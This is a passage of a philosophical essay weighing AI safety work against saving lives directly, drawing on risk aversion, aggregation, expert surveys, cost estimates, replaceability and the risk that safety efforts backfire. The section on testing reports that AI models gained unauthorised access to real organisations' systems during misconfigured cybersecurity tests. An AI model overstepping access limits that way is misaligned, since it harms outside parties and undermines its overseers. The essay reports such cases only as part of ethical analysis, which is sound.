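In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) report that many people would rather relieve poverty than reduce the risk of extinction, even when they believe that reducing the risk does more good in expectation. These people often say they choose this way because they are risk averse. Greaves and colleagues point out that this explanation works only if the aversion is to risk about the difference one makes oneself, and they think this kind of risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, a desire for the world to be better.

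In one of their examples, Jon hears of a landslide in a neighbouring town. If it is severe, he can save six people, but 14 others will die. If it is mild, he can save two, and only one other will die. Someone who always wants to make a bigger difference will hope for the severe landslide, which is clearly not benevolent. Jon's hope does no harm because he cannot choose how severe the landslide is, but being cautious about the difference one makes oneself can lead people to make worse choices.

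Suppose three people are trapped by a flood. There is an even chance that the water will fall, in which case two of them will escape by themselves. Otherwise, none will escape without help. A rescuer can either use a rope or fetch a boat. The rope will save one extra person whether or not the water falls. The boat will save all three if the water stays high, but will arrive too late to help if it falls.

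| | Water falls | Water stays high |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with the rope | 3 | 1 |
| Survivors with the boat | 2 | 3 |

The boat is clearly better. Each option gives an even chance that all three people survive, but if they don't, two survive with the boat and only one with the rope. The boat *stochastically dominates* the rope because it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given number of survivors, and a higher chance of reaching two. But a rescuer who is cautious about the difference she makes may choose the rope, because it lets her save one person for certain. The boat gives her an even chance of saving three, and if she squares the probability, she values that at only ¼ × 3 = 0.75 lives. Greaves and colleagues argue that such preferences violate stochastic dominance and can also lead a group of people to defeat their shared aim.

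Suppose 1,000 rescuers must each choose between saving one person for certain and sending a boat that has a 1 percent chance of saving all 1,000 passengers on a sinking ship, with a different ship for each rescuer. A rescuer who squares the probability will value sending the boat at only 0.1 lives. If all the rescuers think this way, they will save 1,000 people. If they all sent their boats instead, they would save 10,000 on average, and the chance of saving at least 2,000 would be more than 99.9 percent. Even somebody very cautious about the total number of deaths should want them to send the boats.

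AI safety work differs from this example because everyone is trying to prevent the same catastrophe. If a million people each lower its probability by one in a billion, they will very probably save nobody, but if they each save a stranger instead, they will save a million people. A person cautious about how the world goes would still prefer the AI safety work, by about 15 million lives to 0.9 million, but she cannot say that the group is almost sure to do better by choosing it.

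Greaves and colleagues claim only that caring about one's own difference is not benevolence, not that it is always wrong. They also consider whether a desire for a more meaningful life could justify it. A non-consequentialist might say that the person in the running case has a prerogative to want a life in which she has really helped someone. That wish seems legitimate, but a weak reason to give up seven lives in expectation. It would be strange for her to tell people that she had left them in slightly more danger to be sure that she had helped someone.

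### A future worse than extinction

Caution about how the world goes does not always support preventing a catastrophe. Pettigrew compares doing nothing, giving to a charity that tries to prevent human extinction, and giving to an imaginary charity that tries to end humanity painlessly. In his example, there is a one-in-100 chance of extinction in the next century, a one-in-100,000 chance of a very long and happy future, and a one-in-10-million chance of an equally long future that is as miserable as the other is happy. Otherwise, the future will be somewhere in between.

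A donation to the first charity lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 and makes every other future proportionally more likely, including the miserable one. A risk-neutral person gives the happy future 100 times as much weight as the miserable one, because it is 100 times as likely. But if *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, the miserable future gets nearly five times as much weight as the happy one. Doing nothing is then better than preventing extinction but worse than hastening it.

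Pettigrew argues that this conclusion may apply even to people who are not cautious themselves. He imagines that the leader of eight roped hikers must decide, without being able to consult the others, whether to climb a dangerous slope. They all agree on how likely and how bad an injury would be, but three are cautious enough to want to turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because someone whose choice could seriously harm others should give extra weight to the attitudes of the more cautious among them. Since most people are risk averse, a donor deciding on behalf of humanity may have to be cautious too. He leaves open whether we should accept the result or reject one of the longtermist assumptions that lead to it.

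A non-consequentialist can object to hastening extinction because it would violate a side-constraint against killing. But Pettigrew's argument could still give her a reason not to help prevent an AI catastrophe, depending on how likely the good and bad futures are. In his example, most of the expected benefit of preventing extinction comes from a wonderful but extremely unlikely future, so caution greatly reduces the weight of that future. For people now alive, the good outcome is that they live out their lives, which is quite likely.

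We can check this by adding a miserable future to the running case. Suppose humanity still has a 95 percent chance of surviving, but this includes some chance of a future that is as bad for people now alive as an ordinary life is good. The AI safety work makes both kinds of survival proportionally more likely. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the work would do more harm than good only if the miserable future were more than about 45 percent likely. The work might also make that future less likely by helping people keep control of AI.

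### Refusing to add up claims

Someone who is not averse to risk can also prefer the sure rescue if she thinks she must be able to justify her choice to each person separately. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) describes a case in which Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI research that would halve a one-in-a-million chance that a catastrophe kills 100 million people. The research saves 50 people in expectation, but each of the 100 million has only a weak claim to it. Curran argues that a theory that does not add such claims together, or adds them only when they are strong enough, requires Arthur to pay for the treatment.

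Curran decides whether a claim is strong enough by asking whether its holder could refuse to bear the same loss to help the other person. For example, Harry sees a child choking across a road, and crossing would carry a tiny risk of death. He must cross anyway, so a tiny risk of death cannot compete with the child's claim. If the 100 million people faced separate risks, Arthur could tell the patients that he expected to save about 50 others. But an AI catastrophe would kill all of them or none, so he must admit that he expects to save nobody.

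Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* uses a similar argument to support the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. A net may lower a child's risk of death only slightly, but by much more than a donation to AI safety work lowers anyone's. The paper gives even less weight to the claims of people who may never be born, because any particular one of them is so unlikely to exist.

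That does not apply to people now alive, such as Arthur's 100 million, but Curran still thinks their claims are too weak. Her argument implies that the person in the running case must save the stranger. The result could change if a project made a large enough difference. Rethink Priorities concedes that AI safety work could then come before poverty relief for people now alive. If the work lowered everyone's risk of death by several percentage points, their claims might well be strong enough to be added together, since people are often permitted to refuse a risk that large to save a stranger.

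The main reply is that this reasoning would also forbid ordinary disaster prevention. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, considers a volcano with a 0.05 percent chance of killing a city of 10 million. An engineering project could remove the danger but would leave the government unable to treat one dying patient. The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation, and surely the government may choose it. Curran answers that a government which carries out many such projects can expect to save lives eventually, so it can justify the programme as a whole. She thinks AI safety work could not rely on this answer, because the number of projects needed to expect even one success would be impractical.

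She acknowledges difficulties with this answer, including that one could justify a useless project by adding it to a successful programme. She also allows that her argument may be a reason to let claims be added up. The volcano case supports that conclusion, because it is hard to believe that the city's claim to protection depends on how many other disasters the government is trying to prevent.

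## How much one person can lower the risk

Nobody has measured the one-in-a-billion figure in the running case. If the true figure were one in a million, the AI safety work would save 8,000 lives in expectation instead of eight, and choosing to help the stranger would be much harder to defend. If it were one in 100 billion, even a strict consequentialist should help the stranger.

Many experts have estimated how likely an AI catastrophe is. The difference one person makes depends more on how likely her work is to prevent one, and there is far less evidence about that.

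### How likely a catastrophe is

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of those replies.

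The survey's general question about disaster was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (2023 wording, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The researchers' median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 percent. A quarter of them said 1 percent or less, and a quarter said 25 percent or more. Hanania is a little too harsh in concluding from this, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field cannot agree on anything, since nobody would accept even a 1 percent risk of an aeroplane crashing.

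These answers don't quite fit the running case. The question includes futures where people survive but lose control of the world, and it sets no deadline, so some of the risk may fall after everyone now alive has died. AI Impacts also thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. The survey's leader complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. But even a perfect method could only collect opinions, because an unprecedented event has no observed frequency.

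The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a definition of catastrophe that is easier to apply, in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause such a catastrophe. The experts answered once assuming that AI remains only a capable assistant, and once assuming that by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

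| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimates for 2050 are the most relevant to people now alive, because most of today's adults will be dead by 2100 whatever happens with AI. The experts disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would frighten governments into acting before one this large could happen.

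Some higher figures in the press are based on much looser definitions of catastrophe. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the panel counted $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy, as a catastrophe even if nobody died. The same study, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives a rough indication of how much the experts think precautions could achieve. They expected practical measures to make the harms less severe, but still put the chance of catastrophic harm above 5 percent for all 24 risks.

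People who work on AI safety are often more worried than these panels. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. He knows the technology well, but safety researchers are a self-selected group, since people who think the danger is remote rarely choose that job.

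Others doubt that such numbers mean anything. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, points out that a deadly virus would be hard to make, since a single missing or misplaced step can ruin the process. That is a reason to lower the estimate, at least for catastrophes that depend on a virus. Khlaaf's objection is a reason to treat any estimate as tentative, but no one can avoid having one. A donor who gives nothing to AI safety work because nobody can test the probability is acting as if it were very low.

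A reasonable reading of these answers puts the risk of catastrophe over the next few decades between 1 and 10 percent. Across that range, the difference one person makes varies by only a factor of ten. It may vary by less, because people who consider catastrophe very likely often also think the problem is very hard to solve, and so expect each contribution to achieve less.

### What a billion dollars would do

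Someone who wants to be certain, or nearly certain, of saving a life can do it most cheaply overseas. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, gives an average cost of $5,500 per life saved in *Our Top Charities* for the malaria nets it funded through the Against Malaria Foundation from 2022 to 2024. Each net costs about $6 to provide.

GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) uses an example to show where such figures come from. A $3,000 donation saves one life in Nigeria by paying for medicine that protects children during the malaria season. Each monthly treatment costs $1.37 and the average child receives 4.4 of them, so the money protects about 500 children for a season. About 70 percent of malaria deaths occur in that season, and the medicine prevents 46 percent of them. GiveWell combines these numbers with the local death rate and adjusts the result for how other funders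 will react. Each step could be somewhat wrong, but people can check most of them against trials and records.

Estimates for AI safety work have no comparable evidence behind them. If $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000, as Kosonen assumes, it saves an expected 80,000 people now alive, at $12,500 each. Greaves and MacAskill reach the same reduction by supposing that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a thousand and that $1 billion would cut that chance by 1%. They mean both numbers to be low, but the second is only a judgement about what seems plausible.

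The cost per life changes enormously if we vary the two numbers:

| Share of catastrophes that $1 billion would prevent | Chance of catastrophe 0.1% | Chance of catastrophe 1% | Chance of catastrophe 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $12,500 | $1,250 | $250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $125,000 | $12,500 | $2,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.25 million | $125,000 | $25,000 |

Saving a life with malaria nets costs less than with AI safety work in six of the table's nine cells and more in the other three. The table also assumes that a catastrophe would kill everyone. If it killed a tenth of the world's people, every figure would be ten times as high, and AI safety work would be cheaper than nets only in the top right cell.

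Given the expert surveys, the one-in-a-thousand chance in the left column now looks too low. The surveys don't help us choose a row, though, because a billion dollars might pay for a way of testing AI systems that every company adopts, or for research that no company uses. To match malaria nets, the money would have to lower the risk by about one in 44,000, or 0.0023 percentage points. Well-spent money could plausibly do this, but it could just as plausibly achieve only a tenth as much.

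Shulman and Thornley make a stronger case for government spending. They propose measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They too rely on judgement, asking the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

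Suppose they are right and the catastrophe would kill everyone. The measures would then save about 340,000 Americans in expectation, at roughly $1.2 million each. When American agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so the measures easily pass that test even without counting foreigners or future generations. If we count all 8 billion people, the cost falls to $50,000 per life, which is still nine times the cost of saving a life with nets. A government that would otherwise spend the money on road safety should therefore clearly pay for the measures, but this reasoning doesn't give a donor who would otherwise buy nets a reason to do the same.

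However, a donor doesn't have to pay for the measures herself. If her work makes a government one in a million more likely to adopt them, she lowers the risk by

1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000,

which is exactly the difference in the running case. One in a million doesn't seem absurdly optimistic for somebody who spends years on policy in a capital city, though it may be for somebody who signs a petition.

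### Whether these sums overvalue the reduction

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that longtermists overestimate the value of reducing risk, often by many orders of magnitude. He criticizes, for example, Nick Bostrom's calculation that if the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

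Thorstad accepts the multiplication but thinks it is misleading, because it works only if the reduction applies to cumulative risk, the risk that humanity dies out at any time in the next billion years. If the risk in each century is *r*, humanity's chance of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, the risk per century would have to be less than about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. So Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction would require a huge reduction in the risk per century, mostly in centuries that nobody alive today can influence.

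Thorstad also thinks longtermists neglect background risk, the chance that something else will destroy the future one has protected. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent of its current level. On the most favourable of their three models, the programme costs between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad calculates that the cost rises to between $50 and $200 if humanity faces a total extinction risk of 20 percent per century, and to between $250 and $1,000 if the programme also lowers the risk only in this century. He estimates that the best health charities save a year of life for about $100. Finally, he objects that longtermists assume a large future population, although standard demographic models give a significant chance that the population will fall well below a billion.

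In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses a simple model from Toby Ord to draw a more surprising conclusion. Suppose that each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. Somebody who cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and the expected value of all later ones. The cut is therefore worth

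*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

The starting level of risk doesn't affect the value of reducing it by a given fraction, because a higher risk makes the reduction larger but the future it protects shorter. Halving a risk of 20 percent is worth no more than halving one of 2 percent, and even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century of human life. Longtermists can escape this result by claiming that we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a very low level. Thorstad thinks the evidence for that is weak.

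Most of these criticisms are much weaker if we count only people now alive. Bostrom's reduction of a millionth of a percentage point then saves 8,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 80 lives in expectation, rather than 100 million. This benefit doesn't depend on humanity surviving for a billion years or on how many people are born later. Contrary to the simple model, a pessimist about AI also has more reason to act than an optimist. She is protecting a few decades of life for each person, and a high risk shortens those decades only slightly, so halving a 20 percent risk is worth nearly ten times as much as halving a 2 percent risk.

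The background risk of other catastrophes probably only slightly reduces the benefit to people saved by AI safety work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario of rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent, compared with 10 percent for AI alone.

Thorstad's point about timing is more serious. AI risk may recur, because each new generation of systems could be dangerous. Suppose a project saves a woman with 40 years left to live from a catastrophe this decade. If she then faces a 10 percent risk of another AI catastrophe every decade, she will live about 33 of those years on average, so the project is worth about a fifth less than it seemed. This correction matters, and anyone who claims to have lowered "the risk from AI" should say for how long, but the uncertainty about whether the project works at all matters far more.

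### From an average share to one more person

People often estimate one person's difference by starting with what a whole field might achieve and dividing. Suppose that 10,000 people who spend their careers on AI safety together lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. The average share is

1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000,

which saves 8,000 lives in expectation. For comparison, somebody who gave $5,500 a year to malaria nets for 40 years would save about 40.

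Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's growth, estimated in September 2025 that about 1,100 people were working full time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, then the field's main charitable funder, offered about $40 million for technical research in a call for proposals. The field has probably grown since, but 10,000 people would still be several times as many as McAleese counted.

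The average reduction in risk per person can be very different from what the next person would add. It makes sense to start with the most promising projects and the most able recruits, so later recruits usually add less than earlier ones. Suppose that every doubling of the workforce lowers the risk by the same amount. If 10,000 people together lower it by one percentage point, the last of them lowers it by only about one in 9 million, a ninth of the average. Somebody who joined when the field had 1,100 people lowered it by about one in a million. When a person joins can therefore matter a great deal, as well as whether she joins.

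She may also be replaceable. If she takes a job that another candidate would have done 90 percent as well, she adds only a tenth of what she achieves in it. Donations raise the same problem, since a donation may lead another funder to give less. GiveWell (2021) calls this "funging" and allows for it in its estimates.

| | Difference made | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of one percentage point | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
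| Share of the last of 10,000 recruits | 1 in 9 million | 870 |
| The next candidate would have been 90% as good | 1 in 92 million | 87 |
| The field lowers the risk by only 0.01 points | 1 in 9 billion | 0.9 |

Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. None of these assumptions is extreme, but together they lower the figure from 8,000 lives to less than one. The figure in the running case falls between those in the last two rows. All four rows assume that the work doesn't increase the danger, which is not always true.

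Someone who takes a job in AI safety may add more to the field than the difference between how well she and the next-best candidate would do it, because the other candidate may find useful work elsewhere. If the other candidate does AI safety work that would otherwise have gone undone, the field gains almost a whole extra person. If he leaves for a bank, it gains only the difference between the two. An applicant's effect therefore depends on whether the field is short of people or money. When organisations have money but cannot find enough good people, as many of their leaders say, an able applicant is hard to replace. When hundreds of able people apply for each post, somebody who could fund another post may do more than somebody who could fill one.

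People also differ in how much they can lower the risk. Someone who has run a government department, or who is an expert in computer security, might do as much as many average recruits. Most people can't know in advance whether they are like that, but they can often get some idea by applying for jobs and asking employers how close the runner-up was.

### When AI systems do the research

A researcher may soon compete for a task with an AI system rather than another applicant. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published a study in which AI systems that carry out research themselves mitigated all ten failures the study targeted. They add a caveat about comparing the systems with human researchers, so the study doesn't show that human researchers would have done worse or are no longer needed.

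The prospect of automated research makes one kind of contribution look less valuable. If somebody spends two years fixing a known fault that an automated researcher could have fixed the following spring, she prevents at most the harm the fault would have done in the meantime. She may prevent even less if the fault was never going to contribute to a catastrophe. This is another case of replaceability, except that the automated replacement can work on many problems at once and does not have to give up another job.

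Her work may still matter a great deal if it comes early enough. If the most dangerous systems arrive before automated research is reliable, people will have to do the work of protecting against them. Somebody also has to decide which failures to target and check whether a mitigation has removed the fault or only hidden it. A system that might have goals its makers did not intend is a poor choice for checking its own repairs. As automated researchers produce more results, each person who can judge them well may become more valuable, at least until machines can be trusted to do that too.

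The case for giving money instead may also grow stronger. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, argues that if humanity stays in control of very capable AI, people will probably achieve more by paying for its work than by competing with it. It also warns that someone who starts earning to give may be too late if such systems arrive soon. And persuading a legislature to pass a law, or a company to delay a release, depends on trust and authority that people do not readily give to a machine. An extra person who fixes known faults in models is probably easier to replace than before, but an extra person in those persuasive jobs may not be.

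## Efforts that may make the danger worse

If a passer-by wades into the pond and fails to reach the child, the child is usually no worse off than if he had stayed on the bank. AI safety work, however, can increase the danger it was meant to reduce. People who wanted to make AI safer have already made models more useful, founded companies that joined the race to build them, and caused harm while testing them, though in each case they have a serious defence.

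### How safety work can backfire

Methods for controlling an AI system often make it more useful, because customers also want it to do what people intend. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people repeatedly choose the better of two short video clips. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, lets people train a system towards a goal they can recognise but cannot easily define. OpenAI later used it to train language models to follow instructions. In the company's tests, people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. The technique then helped make ChatGPT a huge success in late 2022, and investors invested heavily in the industry.

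Paul Christiano, who led much of the early research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, has defended that work. He argues that other people would soon have found ways to make language models useful, and that safety researchers needed to get a simple method working before they could study harder problems. Both points are plausible. If the technique brought the AI boom forward by only a few months, it may have done little harm, and companies have also used it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. But nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without it, so even in this well-documented case we do not know whether the work lowered or raised the risk.

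Concern about AI has also led people to found companies that build it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose founders feared what advanced AI might do, especially if a single company controlled it. The success of its ChatGPT alarmed Google, which rushed to release a rival within months. Former OpenAI employees who wanted more attention to safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic held back the first version of its model, Claude, in 2022, partly to avoid speeding up the competition, but released it the following year and now competes for the lead. The usual defence of such companies is that others will build powerful AI anyway, so careful people should be among the leaders, where they can study the most advanced models and influence laws and industry practice.

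The fact that someone worse would otherwise do a harmful thing does not by itself justify doing it. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, imagine an arms trader who could sell weapons to a dictator who will use them to murder civilians. If the trader refuses, a less scrupulous competitor will make the sale. He should still refuse, although refusing will save nobody. A safety-minded AI company can offer a stronger defence, because it claims that its presence makes a catastrophe less likely. It is more like a trader who sells the dictator guns that are secretly meant to jam. That trader may be doing the right thing, but only if the guns do jam. Similarly, the company's defence depends on whether its caution lowers the risk by more than the competition it adds raises it, and a company that earns billions by answering yes is a poor judge of that.

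Even testing can cause harm. Anthropic runs cybersecurity tests to learn what safeguards a model needs before release, but *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during misconfigured tests. Releasing models without testing them would probably be more dangerous, so the sensible response is to test more carefully.

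### Counting harm done above harm prevented

Suppose a project has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk of an AI catastrophe by two in a billion, and a 40 percent chance of raising it by one in a billion. With 8 billion people at risk, success would save 16 lives in expectation and backfire would cost eight. The project therefore saves

0.6 × 16 − 0.4 × 8 = 6.4 lives in expectation.

A consequentialist can stop there. Most non-consequentialists think that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. If harm done counts *k* times as much as harm prevented, the project is worth

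9.6 − 3.2 × *k* lives,

which falls to zero when *k* = 3. The result depends heavily on the chance of backfire:

| Chance of backfire | Expected lives saved | Value of *k* at which the project is worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.8 | 4.7 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 3 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Ordinary judgements seem to put *k* well above 3. In a case from Philippa Foot, a driver hurrying to save five people from the incoming tide can reach them in time only by driving over someone on a narrow path. Most people think he must not do it, so killing one person must count more than saving five. With *k* = 5, the AI project would be worth minus 6.4 lives and would seem to be forbidden.

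But the person on the path would die so that five *other* people could live. The AI project might kill the same people it might save, and on balance it raises each person's chance of survival by 0.8 in a billion. Surgery is a better comparison. Suppose an unconscious patient has a 50 percent chance of dying without surgery. There is a 12 percent chance that an operation would save him when he would otherwise have died, and a 4 percent chance that it would kill him when he would otherwise have lived. The operation lowers his chance of dying to 42 percent, so the surgeon should operate. If harm done counted four times as much as harm prevented, it would be wrong for her to operate, which is absurd. When the same people face the danger and receive the benefit, *k* should be close to 1.

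Some efforts could backfire in ways that do not fit this comparison. Researchers might publish a technique that makes extinction slightly less likely but also helps terrorists attack a particular city. If this raises the residents' overall risk, the researchers are endangering them for the sake of others, and the extra weight given to harm applies.

Where it does apply, the duty to help disappears before the act becomes forbidden. In the original example, the project is worth less than one life once *k* is above about 2.7, so saving the stranger is better. Suppose instead that nobody else needs help, and that morality requires the sacrifice only if the project is worth at least two lives. The project is then required while *k* is below about 2.4, optional between 2.4 and 3, and wrong above 3, because her willingness to make the sacrifice would not justify endangering other people.

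These boundaries are far more precise than anyone's knowledge. Someone who thinks that *k* is 2.5 and the chance of backfire is 40 percent would consider the project worth doing, but if the chance is really 50 percent, doing it is wrong. It is hard to believe that anyone has a duty to do something that could be wrong because of such a small error in an estimate, particularly when they could save a stranger without endangering anyone. A duty to do this project is therefore implausible when *k* is near 3, though the person might still have a duty to look for a safer one.

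She can also make the project safer by having it independently reviewed. Suppose reviewers would stop half of the projects that would backfire, without stopping any good ones. The chance of backfire then falls to 20 percent while the chance of success stays at 60 percent, so the project has a positive value as long as *k* is below 6.

Consulting others matters most when anyone can act alone. If ten groups discover the same dangerous technique, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is

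1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent,

assuming they decide independently. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It gives a researcher who is more optimistic than her colleagues a reason to hesitate, even if she cannot find a flaw in her own reasoning.

### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that almost everything people do, not only ambitious projects, carries a risk of doing harm, and that constraints on harming therefore seem to forbid almost any action.

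Someone who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers and so may change which children they have, as in the non-identity problem. Those children will grow up to drive and affect later births too. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. Over the centuries, one trip to buy milk may therefore cause hundreds or thousands of deaths that would not otherwise have happened, and prevent about as many.

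MacAskill and Mogensen compare a trip to the supermarket for milk to rolling enchanted dice. A low total saves someone's life, a high total kills someone, and the player gets $1 for rolling. Most non-consequentialists would say that she must not roll, because the chance of saving one person does not make up for the chance of killing another. Suppose the trip causes 1,000 deaths on average and prevents 1,000 others. If harm done counts three times as much as harm prevented, the trip is worth 1,000 − 3,000 = −2,000 lives, which the benefit of getting milk cannot outweigh.

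People will die in accidents even if she stays at home, but then she merely allows their deaths. She also allows other people to be saved. Actively helping people does not seem to be so much better than allowing others to help them that it could offset the special badness of doing harm. Suppose you have the only vial of a drug, and can either save one person with it yourself or let somebody else use it to save five. You should clearly hand it over.

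It follows that people should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen mention the Jain practice of *sallekhana*, in which a devout person sits motionless until he starves, but they think the conclusion is absurd and that non-consequentialists must therefore give something up. The argument also doesn't help someone who prefers local aid. Saving the stranger has especially large unforeseen effects, because he will go on to influence other people for the rest of his life.

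James Lenman would reply that people may disregard effects they cannot foresee. But if he means effects below some fixed probability, his reply has the same fault as other de minimis thresholds set without regard to how many people might die.

The length and obscurity of the causal chain also make no difference. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a magician's box full of mysterious machinery with a button on top. If somebody presses the button and a woman in the front row dies as a result, he has killed her, however many parts moved in between.

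Sitting still may not always count as merely allowing harm. If an earthquake throws a man on top of a woman and she suffocates because he refuses to move, he seems to have killed her. MacAskill and Mogensen are unsure what makes this a killing, so they are not certain that their argument supports sitting still. If it doesn't, they expect it to require something almost as bad, such as giving in to every impulse and never making plans.

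MacAskill and Mogensen favour a different way to avoid paralysis. The argument assumes that an action's intended benefits are small compared with its unforeseen effects on later generations. This is true of buying milk, but perhaps not of trying to prevent a pandemic or another threat to humanity's survival, where the intended benefits are equally enormous. Non-consequentialists could therefore escape paralysis by devoting their lives to improving the very long-term future. MacAskill and Mogensen accept that this is extremely demanding, but they note that consequentialism is equally demanding and that they have never thought this a good objection to it.

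Aiming at the long term does not guarantee an escape from this problem, because someone who prevents human extinction helps bring about every later murder as well as every later act of kindness. If harm done counts several times as much as benefits, she needs to know that the good in the future will outweigh the harm by at least that ratio, which it may well do.

Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, explores a more modest solution, on which the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing it only when the act, judged beforehand, increases somebody's risk. Driving to the supermarket may lead to deaths centuries from now, but it is as likely to prevent any particular person's death as to cause it. On this view, the drive therefore needs no special justification.

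MacAskill and Mogensen had already used a case from Frances Kamm to reject a similar idea. A town considers buying an ambulance that will automatically run over a pedestrian whenever that is the only way to get a larger number of patients to hospital in time. Everyone in the town has the same chance of being a patient and the same chance of being the pedestrian, so the ambulance makes each of them safer. Yet buying it still seems wrong.

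This is a serious difficulty for Unruh's view, but it matters less for AI safety work. The ambulance saves the patients on board but kills a pedestrian. If an AI project backfires and causes a catastrophe, everyone dies, so nobody is saved through someone else's death. The project is therefore closer to the surgeon's operation, and Unruh's view gives the right answer in both cases. Her view also explains why an AI company may not use the same excuse if its work makes a catastrophe more likely overall. The company then raises everyone's risk, so the full constraint against harming applies.

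### When nobody can estimate the chance of backfire

That test requires knowing whether a project raises or lowers people's risk, but sometimes nobody can defend any particular probability. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about an action's effects and thinks only one is a real problem.

Helping an old lady across the road might lead, through a long series of accidents, to the birth of a murderous dictator in the next century. But not helping her might have the same result, and there is no reason to think one more likely than the other. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. The unforeseen effects will not actually cancel out, and their total is likely to be much larger than the benefit to the old lady. But because any disaster that might follow from helping her could just as plausibly follow from not helping, these effects make no difference to the *expected*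 value of helping her.

In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no clear way to weigh them. In Greaves's example, a malaria net may save a child's life, but saving children also affects the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Paying for health care from abroad might also weaken people's demands on their own government. These arguments are not symmetrical, so it would be arbitrary to assume that they balance. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that the problem is worse than she allows.

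Much AI safety work is like this. Training a model to follow instructions may prevent it from pursuing dangerous goals, but it may also bring more dangerous models sooner. Someone who has studied both arguments might only be able to put the chance of backfire between 20 and 80 percent. If the possible effects are the same as before, the project's expected result would then range from 11.2 lives saved to 3.2 lives lost.

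Greaves considers three rules for someone who has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Under the liberal rule, an act is permitted unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range. Under the restrictive rule, it is permitted only if no alternative is better on any of them. Under the third, called supervaluational, there is no fact about whether an act is permitted when the probabilities disagree about it. Suppose the choice is between the AI project, saving the stranger for certain and doing nothing, and that we leave aside the cost to the agent and the stranger's effects on the distant future. The rules then give these results:

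| | AI project | Save the stranger | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal rule | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
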